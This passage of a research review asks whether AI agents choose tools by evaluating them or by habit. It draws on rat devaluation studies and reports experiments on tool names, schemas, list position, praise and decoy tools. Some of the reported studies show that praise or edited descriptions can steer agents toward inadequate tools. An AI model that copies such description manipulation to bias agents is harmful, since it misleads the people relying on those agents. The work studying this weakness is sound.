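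The other version of the compatibility view comes from the psychology of learning, where Anthony Dickinson and others distinguished goal-directed actions from habits in the 1980s. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action leads to and currently wanting that outcome. A habit is a response to a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, and it occurs even if the animal no longer wants the reward. The same animal can have both, and an action can change from one to the other.

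Daw, Niv and Dayan turned this distinction into a computational theory in 2005. A model-free system stores a running value for each action, based on how well the action has paid off. A model-based system works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain, which after long practice tends to be the stored one. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a later hybrid of the two, in which the value of an action a is

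Q(a) = w · Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(a).

Q_MB is the model-based value, and Q_MF is the stored, model-free value. The weight w ranges from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure look-ahead).

Suppose a model of this kind has to multiply two numbers. Web search has often worked, so it has a stored value of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the calculator. If the model predicted the result of using each tool for this task, it would value the search at 0.2 and the calculator at 0.8.

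| w | Web search | Calculator | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Web search |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.59 | Web search |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | Calculator |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Calculator |

The call changes at w = 0.4. Below that, the model evaluates its options to some extent but makes the same call it would make if it didn't, so we can infer little about the weight from a single call.

Psychologists estimate w with a two-step task. People choose between option A, which usually leads to the left-hand place, and option B, which usually leads to the right-hand one. Each option occasionally leads to the other place, and the two places give rewards at different rates. Suppose A leads to the right-hand place this time, and a reward follows. A model-free learner repeats A because it was followed by a reward. A model-based learner switches to B because B is more likely to lead back to the right-hand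 place. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes this switch as characteristic of model-based strategies and cites evidence that people make it less often when their working memory is overloaded.

If language models fall on such a scale, they should act more from habit on requests that closely resemble many training examples, and less when the task is unfamiliar or when they can write out their reasoning first. Proponents of this view have to make such predictions in advance, because without a stated rule for what moves a model along the scale, the view could fit any result.

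### The outcome-devaluation test

A rat that presses a lever for sugar water may do so to get the sugar or out of habit, and you can't tell which just by watching it. The outcome-devaluation test distinguishes the two by making the sugar worthless to the rat without changing the lever.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical procedure. Rats first learned to press a lever for a sucrose solution. On three days after training, the researchers let them drink it freely in plastic tubs, away from the lever. They then injected half of the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill and puts them off the taste, and the other half with harmless saline. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever for ten minutes, during which pressing it produced nothing.

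The sick rats had never become ill after pressing the lever. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings sugar and that sugar is now unpleasant. A rat that combines them is acting towards a goal, while one that presses as much as the healthy rats is acting from habit.

The lever has to produce nothing during the test, because a rat that tasted the sugar again could learn from the experience. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, for example, devaluation did not affect the rats' lever pressing when there were no rewards. Once the sugar returned, saline-treated rats with an aversion to it pressed less than rats without one, which the researchers explain as direct punishment of a habit.

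The unrewarded part of that experiment also supports the scale. The rats kept pressing the lever, but they checked the food tray less often than rats for which the food had kept its value. They had learned that the food was bad, and this affected how often they checked the tray but not whether they pressed the lever. It would therefore be a mistake to classify a whole animal as habitual or goal-directed, and the same may be true of a language model that handles some tools more sensibly than others.

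With two levers and two rewards, one measure is the devaluation index from *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*:

(presses for the valued reward − presses for the devalued reward) / (all presses).

A rat that presses 60 times for the reward it still wants and 20 times for the other scores 0.5. If it presses equally for both, it scores 0, which is a sign of habit.

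Evidence is mixed for the claim, often made in textbooks, that long training turns actions into habits. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial for some rats, and these rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within a few more. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. A conspicuous cue at the start of every trial may matter more than the amount of practice. In tool calls, a possible counterpart to this cue is the text that the scaffold puts before every request, which is much the same each time.

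### The same test for a tool

A devaluation test for tool calls must make a tool's results less useful without changing the tool's metadata or the user's request. Suppose an agent has two tools for answering questions about deliveries. `carrier_eta` returns the carrier's estimate of a parcel's arrival time, and `depot_eta` returns the depot's estimate. During training, the estimates are equally accurate, and the experimenter offers one tool at a time so that the model learns to use both.

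The experimenter then adds a notice to the conversation saying that, since Monday, hauliers have been working out arrival times from last year's timetable. The notice doesn't name a tool or forbid any call. With both tools now available, a user asks when a parcel will arrive, and the experimenter records which tool the model calls first, before any result comes back. To prefer `depot_eta`, the model has to connect the other tool with the haulier's estimate and infer from the notice that this estimate is now less reliable.

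In half of the trials, the notice is about the depot's estimates instead, which balances out any preference for a tool's name or its position in the list. If the model makes 80 calls to the tool whose results are still good and 20 to the other, the index is 0.6. Near-equal numbers of calls give an index close to 0. Before calling that a habit, the experimenter should ask the model which estimate is more reliable. This question serves the same purpose as the food tray in the rat experiment. A model that names the right estimate but still calls the wrong tool has understood the notice and not used it to choose a tool.

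Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a related design for language-model agents, though not specifically for tool calls. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. If long practice creates habits, only the copy with long training should keep pursuing the outcome. If the agent never properly learned which action leads to which outcome, both copies should keep pursuing it. Schulz and Scheuber note that five attempts to create habits in healthy people through overtraining failed, so a clear effect in a language model would differ from those human results.

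They also object that a language model, unlike a rat, has been exposed to texts about habits and devaluation, so it may simply produce the behaviour those texts describe. To check this, they suggest describing the training history to an untrained copy and seeing whether it behaves the same way. The objection matters a great deal for studying human compulsions but less for tool selection, because a model that changes its call when the results lose their value meets the definition of evaluated choice, wherever it learned to do so.

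Simple word association is a bigger worry. The words "last year's" might make the model less likely to produce anything related to transport companies, without any reasoning about results. The different wording in the notice ("hauliers") and the tool's name ("carrier") makes this less likely, but a model can associate synonyms too. *Do bots feel bad?* proposes a way to give feedback without words in a game where a model moves around a grid. The experimenter would signal good and bad moves only by steering the model's activations, see whether the model learns to seek the rewarded squares, and then reverse the rewards.

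Passing a devaluation test also doesn't show that the model thought through the consequences. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes learners that store a prediction of what each action leads to, ψ(a), separately from a set of weights w for how valuable each kind of result is. The value of an action is then

Q(a) = ψ(a) · w.

When a result loses its value, only w has to change, so the learner adapts at once without looking ahead. The learner fails if the action starts leading to different results, because ψ is then out of date. A second notice could test for this failure by stating that the two tools' data feeds have been swapped.

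### Related tests on language models

Momennejad and colleagues tested both kinds of change in their 2023 study. In one prompt, room 1 leads to a chest with 10 dollars and room 2 leads to one with 50. The player is then dropped further along the first route and finds that its chest now holds 100 dollars, so the right choice changes from room 2 to room 1. On problems of this type, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for finding a one-step path. On problems where the doors led somewhere new, it averaged 0.60.

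These scores come from models that are long out of date, and the larger models in Qin and colleagues' study handled implied relationships well. The design also differs from devaluation because the models had seen each route only once, in the prompt, and had no opportunity to form a habit. The test could therefore detect poor planning, but not whether planning had overcome a habit.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing for habits because they followed models through training. They fine-tuned seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on example transcripts from three simulated environments and tested them at intervals. At each test, they kept the situation fixed and replaced the task with one for which the action in the original transcript was wrong. If the original action was to choose a blue product, for example, the new task might require a red one.

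In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. Qwen3-4B also repeated it more often after RL than before. In one case, Qwen3-8B, which had trained on examples that began by restating the task, correctly wrote that two phones had to go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a nearby drawer. Like the rats that avoided the food tray but kept pressing the lever, it did not act on information it had.

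Liu and colleagues changed the request, whereas a devaluation test keeps the request and changes the value of the result. Their experiment therefore isn't quite a devaluation test either, and this difference makes the models' persistence more surprising in one way. If the models had merely learned to pair requests with actions, a new request should have changed the action, so the rest of the situation must have been triggering it.

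Training can also reduce this persistence. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when the correct response stops being more predictable under its own task than under a similar one, relative to the starting model. Qwen3-8B then repeated unsuitable actions less often, and its average success on unfamiliar types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. This fits the idea of a scale along which training can move a model in either direction.

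### Where the views part

The levels version of the compatibility view makes few predictions of its own, so the last column below gives those of the scale version.

| Question | Association view | Decision view | A scale between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a tool's description is attractive but its function is wrong for the task, does the model still call it? | Often | Rarely, if the text reveals the function | More often on routine requests |
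| Does further training on the same tools make selection less responsive to changes in them? | Yes | Not if the model keeps comparing them | Yes, unless the training tasks vary enough |
| Does the model call a tool less when it could manage without it, or when calls cost more? | Only if the request contains a familiar cue | Yes | Partly |
| Does anything inside the model track how useful each tool would be, and does altering it change the call? | No, only cues for particular calls | Yes | Yes, alongside such cues |
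| Can written reasoning change which tool the model calls? | Only by adding new cues | Yes, by improving the comparison | Yes, mostly on unfamiliar tasks |
| If the goal changes partway through a series of calls, do the remaining calls change? | Not if the usual next step is obvious | Yes | Less often in well-practised sequences |

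## Does the choice follow what a tool does or how it is described?

A model's first call can reflect what a tool does only to the extent that the tool's metadata describes it. Some of that text is relevant to the task, such as a limit on file size or a required input, but praise for the tool and its position in the list are not. If models evaluate tools, the relevant information should determine the call whenever one tool is more useful than another. However, much of the evidence comes from equally useful tools, where something else has to determine the choice.

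### Changing one field at a time

Tools that do the same job can be presented to a model in quite different ways. In metadata for 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email` with 78 different sets of parameters. They then wrote variants of tools for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, reporting a software problem (an "issue") and proposing a change to a program (a "pull request"). Each comparison offered two, three or five tools that differed only in the tool's name, its description, its parameter schema or the name of the server supplying it. Each task had 50 requests, and each tool appeared equally often in every position. Reasoning was off or minimal, as in the comparisons described earlier.

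To separate the effect of a field from the effect of position, they used a conditional logit model, which gives every tool a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(model picks tool i) = exp(β · xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σ exp(β · xⱼ + γⱼ), summed over the tools on offer.

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the first version of the field and 0 if it has the second. β is the advantage of the first version over the second, and γᵢ is the advantage of position i over the last position. The coefficients below are for GPT-5.4 mini with three email tools. The probabilities are for a case where only one of the three tools has the favoured version and position makes no difference. An even split would be 33%.

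| Field | Favoured version | Other version | β | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` | 2.39 | 85% |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` | 1.98 | 78% |
| Description | Explains the parameters | One short sentence | 1.37 | 66% |
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 4.13 | 97% |

For example, exp(4.13) for the schema is about 62, and 62 / (62 + 1 + 1) is about 97%. Across all tasks and models, the schema had the largest clear effect in 19 of 30 conditions.

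For names and schemas, the version coded as 1 was the more common one among real tools. A preference for it could therefore be a preference for familiar text. But in that case common tool names should have helped too, and their effect was distinguishable from zero in only 6 of 29 estimates. (All of these names described the tools accurately, unlike the erased or misleading names that other researchers have tried on fine-tuned models.)

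Schema changes also tended to matter more when they removed information. In the issue task, the rarer schema had a single parameter, `params_dict`, with no list of its contents. All five models picked a tool with separate, labelled fields in at least 93% of trials. In the order task, the rarer schema grouped three fields under one heading but still listed them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no clear preference. A careful reader would probably choose similarly.

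The wording of the request also mattered. In the pull-request task, one tool had separate fields for a project's owner and name, and the other had one field for both. When requests gave the owner and name separately, all five models favoured the tool with separate fields. When requests gave them as a single path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", this preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with one field (its coefficient went from 6.05 to −1.01). A fixed preference for common schemas can't explain this change. The models responded to how well the tool matched the request, although that match may be only a resemblance between two pieces of text.

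One result is harder to reconcile with the idea that agents evaluate tools. The logit model assumes that a tool's score doesn't depend on the other tools available. But with three email tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash strongly favoured a full description when only one tool had it (3.50), and favoured the short description when two tools had the full one (−1.83). It seems to have favoured whichever description differed from the other two, which has nothing to do with how well a tool sends email.

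Position mattered most when the other differences between tools had little effect. In a further experiment, the two email tools differed in all four fields at once. The schema effect for GPT-5.4 mini was 3.92, no model's tool-name effect exceeded 1.66, and the position effect ranged from 0.71 to 2.46 in the four models with precise estimates. Suppose the position effect is 2.46 and favors the first tool. If the second tool has a schema advantage of 3.92, its net advantage is 1.46, and the model picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.46)), or 81%. If its only advantage is a name effect of 1.66, it has a net disadvantage of 0.80, and the probability is 31%. This explains how models can nearly always choose the first of two order tools when only the names differ, but choose regardless of position when the schemas differ enough.

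### Real tools that do the same job

Li and colleagues wrote their own tools, while *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took tools from an online marketplace and sorted them into ten groups of five. All the tools in a group did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. Each group came with 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The models saw each request five times, with the tool list rotated, and wrote a short chain of thought before each call.

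The researchers measured bias as the distance between a model's picks and an even split:

δ = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of picks that went to tool i. If a model picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, δ is ½ · (0.4 + 4 · 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of its picks would have to move to produce an even split. The same formula works for positions in the list.

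| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA (7B) | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Position bias was usually low in groups where a model had a favourite tool and high in groups where it had none. Most of the models had similar favourites. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was the similarity between its description and the request, but a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation for every model.

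Changing the tools' text changed which ones the models picked, but not consistently. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity with Gemini in one group of tools but made hardly any difference in another. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions of all the tools, Gemini and GPT-3.5 concentrated their picks more on particular tools. A model with nothing left to evaluate might be expected to spread its picks more evenly, but parts of the schemas were still readable, and the models may have relied on those.

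The researchers also tested whether exposure in training makes a tool a favourite. They continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool, and that tool's share of picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This is direct evidence of a learned association, but the share is still below the 20% that an even split would give, so exposure alone did not make the tool a favourite.

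Some of these preferences may have had good reasons. GPT-4 and the researchers judged the tools in each group to be equivalent, but real services differ in how easy they are to use. One weather tool remained unpopular even after the researchers tried to remove the bias by picking a suitable tool at random and offering the model only that one. They suspect the model had trouble using it.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two copies of the same tool. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

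The researchers then edited one copy's description, leaving the tool unchanged, and showed the models each pair in both orders. With the most heavily edited descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio was about 11 to 1. Among ten models, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the most sensitive to one type of edit, so reasoning evidently doesn't remove the effect.

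Faghih and colleagues conclude that descriptions are an unreliable basis for selecting tools, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent selects tools, because both copies worked equally well and GPT-4.1 completed about as many cases with the edited descriptions (80.6%) as with identical ones (81.0%).

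The 12-to-1 ratio also doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to the edits. If a model always takes the tool with the higher score, any difference between two otherwise identical tools, however small, will decide every trial. To measure the weight of wording or position, researchers have to test it against a real difference between the tools.

### What a tie can show

Position effects look like strong evidence for learned association, because a tool's place in a list has nothing to do with what it does. The usual reply is that any rule will do when the options are equally good. As Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in "Picking and Choosing" (1977), used "choosing" only for cases where someone takes an option because they prefer it to the others. Someone who takes one of several identical tins from a shelf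 is only picking, and we wouldn't conclude that they never choose.

People also have position biases. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, none of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 songs in which people favoured early positions far more than most language models did. If a position bias meant that language models don't make choices, it would mean the same for people.

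There is some direct evidence that models use position to break ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes labelled A and B, and some models answered "A" with the outcomes in either order. The paper argues that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to name one option. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and the paper supports its argument by comparing models of preference that do and don't average in this way.

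Blankenstein and colleagues' attempt to remove the bias also fits the reply. They gave Qwen3-14B a request and eight tools and asked it only to list the tools that could do the job. Over 99% of the tools it listed were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones. So a fairly small model could judge what the tools did, at least when asked directly. Most of the bias left to remove was among tools that would have worked.

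A preference for the first tool may come from a sensible procedure. An agent could check each tool in order and stop at the first one that would do the job. If every tool were suitable, this would look the same as blindly taking the first. Putting an unsuitable tool first tells the two apart. When Li and colleagues did this in their requests for a copied email, all five models passed over the unsuitable tool.

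But this procedure can't explain every position effect. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two equally neutral listings in 79% of trials. In Li and colleagues' order task, the same model always took the first tool when only the names or descriptions differed. A habit of taking the first tool would not produce both results, which look more like an arbitrary tie-break that depends on details of the prompt.

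The reply about ties can be tested, because it implies that position and praise should stop mattering once one tool is clearly better.

### When one tool is worse

In the simplest case, models choose a tool by what it does. The models Li and colleagues tested chose the first-listed email tool in 81% to 100% of trials when the request didn't mention a copy, but the order of the tools had no effect when the request did mention one.

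When the tool that could send copies also had the misleading field name `recipient_id`, however, the models picked it in only 3% to 25% of trials where the request didn't mention a copy. All five models picked it more often when the request asked for a copy, but three still often called the tool that couldn't send one.

These were not ties. The settings allowed the models to reply without calling a tool, so they could have asked for a required ID if they thought they lacked one. Yet at least 92 of every 100 trials contained exactly one call. Repeating the experiment with a description stating that `recipient_id` takes an email address would help settle the matter. If the three models still avoided the tool, misunderstanding would no longer be a good explanation.

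Wang compared how praise and real limitations affect tool choice. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, had to call one of two tools, with no more than 64 tokens of output. When the tools were equally suitable, praise with no factual content raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini.

In other trials, the praised tool could not do the job. For example, one request was for a weather forecast for Nairobi, and the praised tool covered only the United States. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the region or language the request needed, however much the tool was praised. Nano's preference for the first-listed tool also disappeared, as the reply about ties predicts. Nano had picked a tool more often when it was listed first than when it was listed second, by 72 points with identical listings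 and 47 with equivalent ones. The gap was 0 when only one tool had the needed coverage.

Praise did have an effect when the limitation was a number. Wang separated these cases only after seeing the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

| The task needs | Limits of the two tools | Nano picks the inadequate tool, no praise | With praise on that tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of 300 MB | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
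| 15 sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| 40 people at a meeting | 5 or 100 | 5% | 35% |
| An email to 120 people | 3 or 500 | 0% | 20% |
| A certain region or language | Covered or not | 0% | 0% |

The file task required nano to compare megabytes with gigabytes, and it did no better than chance even without praise. An agent that can't work out which tool is adequate may reasonably rely on a recommendation. The email task is more damaging because nano could make the comparison. It never picked the inadequate tool without praise, but in a fifth of trials with praise it picked a tool that could reach only 3 of 120 people. The reply about ties doesn't apply here. Mini was more resistant. It attempted two numerical tasks in Wang's main set, and praise misled it only in the one about sources, where it picked the inadequate tool in 43% of trials.

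List position affected the choice in these cases too. When the inadequate tool's description included praise, nano picked the adequate tool in 49% of trials overall. This works out to about 85% when the adequate tool was second in the list and 13% when it was first. Putting the limits in labelled fields and leaving out the praise raised the overall figure to 88%. The tools' abilities had not changed, so nano's choice depended on how easy the text made it to compare them.

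Wang also compared the effects of praise and checkable facts, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. For nano, a fact of this kind raised a tool's share by 28 points, and a single superlative raised it by 31. The fact should arguably have a larger effect on a model that weighs evidence, but it may have been nearly as irrelevant as the superlative, because forecast resolution hardly matters to someone who wants tomorrow's temperature.

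In long lists, an option's position can also outweigh whether it is correct. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), researchers gave models questions with one right answer, kept the wrong answers fixed and moved the right one around. As the number of options grew, the models' predictions shifted towards early options and depended less on where the right answer was. Reversing the numbers attached to the options made no difference, so the models weren't simply favouring low numbers. The options were answers rather than tools, but agents can also face long lists of tools. Beam's training tasks, for example, had an average of 62 tools available.

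Shopping is an intermediate case. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had agents choose among eight products while randomly varying position, price, rating and number of reviews. According to Wang, the agents showed position biases that differed between models. Because the products were unequal, position wasn't only breaking exact ties, though it may have been breaking close ones.

### Plausible tools that are wrong

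Anand and Chattaraj built their whole experiment around wrong tools. They gave agents 120 tasks and 12 ordinary tools for weather, mathematics, files, web search and databases, mixed with the lookalike decoys described earlier, which they call canary tools. Each decoy differs from its original in one respect, so a call to it points to a particular weakness. The amount of reasoning varied with each provider's default settings.

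The main measure is the share of an agent's calls that went to decoys, averaged over tasks. It was 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.049 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.178 for GPT-5.2, 0.291 for Qwen3-8B, 0.311 for GPT-4.1 and 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model's place in its developer's range did not reliably predict its share, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower one than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

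The next table gives, for each type of decoy, the share of tasks containing that type in which a model called it at least once.

| Type of decoy | What is wrong with it | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated capability | Claims powers that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Hidden prerequisite | Needs a login that its description leaves out | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
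| Too specific | Works for only one case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Stale data | Has a reworded name and returns stored results | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Out of date | Carries an old date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Impossible argument | Requires a value the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

How strongly these errors are evidence against the model evaluating its tools depends on whether it could have known better. If a description doesn't mention that a tool needs a login, the model has little information to judge by. A tool with inflated claims also isn't clearly worse based on its description. When asked for news about NVIDIA's earnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called `advanced_news_search` instead of `news_search`, and a person with no information about price or speed might do the same. It also erred by using a Mumbai-specific forecast tool when the user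 wanted a five-day forecast for Mumbai. The main objection to that tool is that it had no parameter for the number of days.

In the last three rows, where the metadata did reveal the problem, the hosted models called the decoys in about 2% of tasks or fewer, while the two small models called them in 12% to 29%. The hosted models' low rates are good evidence that they select tools by function when the text makes the function clear. Ties do not explain the small models' mistakes, because a search tool holding a snapshot from 2023 is a bad way to find the latest news. Those mistakes may still come from poor reading comprehension rather than association, since Llama 3.1 8B completed only 23% of its tasks.

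A strong model might have avoided decoys just by recognising suspicious phrases. To check this, Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording of three types of decoy and repeated the test. For the three most advanced models, the average share of calls to decoys hardly changed (0.079 before and 0.075 after), so these models hadn't been avoiding decoys by recognising those exact phrases. GPT-4.1 called the tools with inflated claims in 57.9% of tasks before the change and 49.2% after. The stronger claims had led to some of those calls, but most continued with the milder wording, perhaps because the decoys kept names like `advanced_convert_units`.

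When every task contained all six types of decoy, GPT-4.1 called those with inflated claims in only 28.6% of tasks. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that the extra decoys made capable models read more carefully. The comparison is confounded, however, because the decoys now also appeared in tasks that hadn't previously included them. By contrast, the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that went to decoys rose from 0.291 to 0.715 as it called them repeatedly.

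Unlike the models in Li and colleagues' experiments, these agents also received results from their calls, so they could correct a bad choice. After calling a decoy, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to call a suitable tool in 82% of 11 runs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18% of 162 runs. Across all models, agents completed the task in 52% of the runs in which they recovered, compared with 16% of those in which they didn't. Recovery is a rough measure of whether an agent responds to what a tool does, because an error message makes the problem obvious but an outdated search result may not.

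*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test. Several groups of tools can do the same job, and partway through a session the experimenters change which group is reliable. An agent that switches to the newly reliable group is responding to the results it gets rather than calling the old group out of habit.

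## Does training teach memorised names and irrelevant cues?

Experiments on finished models can show that a familiar word or a tool's position in a list affects tool selection, but not whether training caused this. To find that out, researchers have to train a model and compare it with the one they started from. Two groups did this in 2026 with the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and no separate reasoning mode. One group found that a copy trained by RL handled misleading tool names better than a copy trained by SFT. The other found that RL can teach a model to search the web in response to a tag unrelated to the question.

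### One model trained two ways

Lv and colleagues trained one copy of the model by SFT and another by GRPO, with the same 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced the names and phone numbers in their database with random strings and kept the test places out of the training data, so neither copy could answer from memory. They then changed the tools in four ways:

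- **Random identifier.** A tool's name became something like `Tool_a2fb`, while its description and parameters stayed the same.
- **Forbidden name.** A tool kept its familiar name, but its new description ruled out the old use. Another tool, with an unfamiliar name, took over the job.
- **Changed rule.** A ticket-price tool that used to return half the full price, for example, now returned a tenth of it.
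- **Reversed dependence.** In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates to its phone number, and the number back to the name. In the test, each link ran the other way, so the name led directly to the phone number.

The table gives accuracy on 880 test questions, not all of which needed an altered tool. The figure in brackets is the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. For the first three changes, the figures are averages over two or three tools, which the researchers altered one at a time.

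| Change | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| Random identifier | 22% (76%) | 65% (79%) | 86% (94%) |
| Forbidden name | 21% (71%) | 50% (61%) | 69% (75%) |
| Changed rule | 29% (100%) | 73% (88%) | 92% (101%) |
| Reversed dependence | 20% (69%) | 40% (48%) | 44% (48%) |

With random identifiers, the SFT copy's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, but the starting model lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy without any training on these tools. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that training taught the model to memorise names. Names carry information, and how much a model relies on them depends on what else the metadata contains. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function and argument names with uninformative ones. Performance fell by about 3% on a dataset with detailed descriptions and to nearly zero on two datasets with more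 generic descriptions.

Models of the same size also differ in how much they rely on tool names. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that removed the names of 15 tools but kept their descriptions. Qwen 3 4B still made the right call every time, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. The base version of Gemma, which has no instruction tuning, fell from 73% to 47%, so some reliance on names comes from pretraining.

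The forbidden-name test is more revealing because the familiar name now belongs to the wrong tool. The starting model called the forbidden tool at an average rate of 3.7%, the SFT copy at 17.7% and the RL copy at 3.8%. SFT therefore taught the model to associate certain requests with a name, strongly enough to override the description in many cases. Reading the description didn't always prevent the mistake. In one failed case, the forbidden tool was meant for testing connections and returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. The model repeated this in its reasoning, but still called the tool and gave the result as the distance between two other places.

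Lv and colleagues suggest that RL makes a model examine descriptions because failed calls reduce its reward. However, names and functions always matched during training, so a model that relied on names alone would have received just as much reward. Given the nearly identical rates of 3.7% and 3.8%, a simpler explanation is that the starting model could already use descriptions, and that RL preserved this ability while SFT damaged it. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 30 times higher for SFT than for RL, and this may also have contributed to the difference.

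The RL-trained model kept 94% of its accuracy when random identifiers replaced the names, compared with 76% for the starting model. The difference may partly reflect general competence, since the starting model failed most questions even with the original tools.

The researchers also report that both copies became less robust as training went on. Their forbidden-name results support this for the RL copy, which kept 89% of its accuracy after 40 steps but only 75% after 280. The SFT copy kept 53% after 200 steps and 61% after 800, so most of its loss of robustness occurred in the first 200 steps.

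In the changed-rule test, the correct tool call was the same as before, and the model only had to interpret the result differently. In one question, it had to work out the full price of a ticket from the discounted price of 18.8 that the tool returned. The SFT copy wrote that the discount factor was now 0.1, then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. The answer would be 94 if the factor were 0.2, which the child-ticket tool used in training.

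A further test added a new tool that did the work of two old ones. Both kinds of training made the model less likely to use it. The starting model called it at an average rate of 15%, the RL copy at 8% and the SFT copy at less than 1%. Ignoring the new tool hardly affected the trained copies' accuracy, because the old tools still worked, but it meant making an extra call.

### The failure that SFT and RL share

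Both trained copies lost about half of their accuracy when the dependence was reversed, while the starting model lost less than a third. The documentation described the new order, but Lv and colleagues found that both copies often acted as though the old order still applied. The RL copy also made fewer calls, 1.8 per question instead of 2.7.

The reversed tools also had new names, which could explain part of the drop, but the RL copy had coped well with new names alone. In a separate test, the researchers moved the task from places to medical registration, using 12 renamed tools with the same dependencies as before. The RL copy kept 96% of its accuracy and the SFT copy kept 72%. RL therefore seems to have taught the model a fixed order of steps that it could apply to renamed tools but not easily rearrange.

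This is the best evidence in the study that RL also produces learned associations. Training had always rewarded the same order, and the model kept to it even when the text it was given described a different one. Both copies still answered about twice as many questions as the starting model, so the habit limited the gains from training but did not eliminate them. The SFT figure is also unstable, since it was only 15% at the previous checkpoint, 200 steps earlier.

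Synthetic tools might exaggerate such failures, so the researchers replaced their distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both copies. The RL copy again handled altered names and instructions to switch tools better than the SFT copy did. The researchers did not repeat the reversed-dependence test with the live service.

### Training on altered examples

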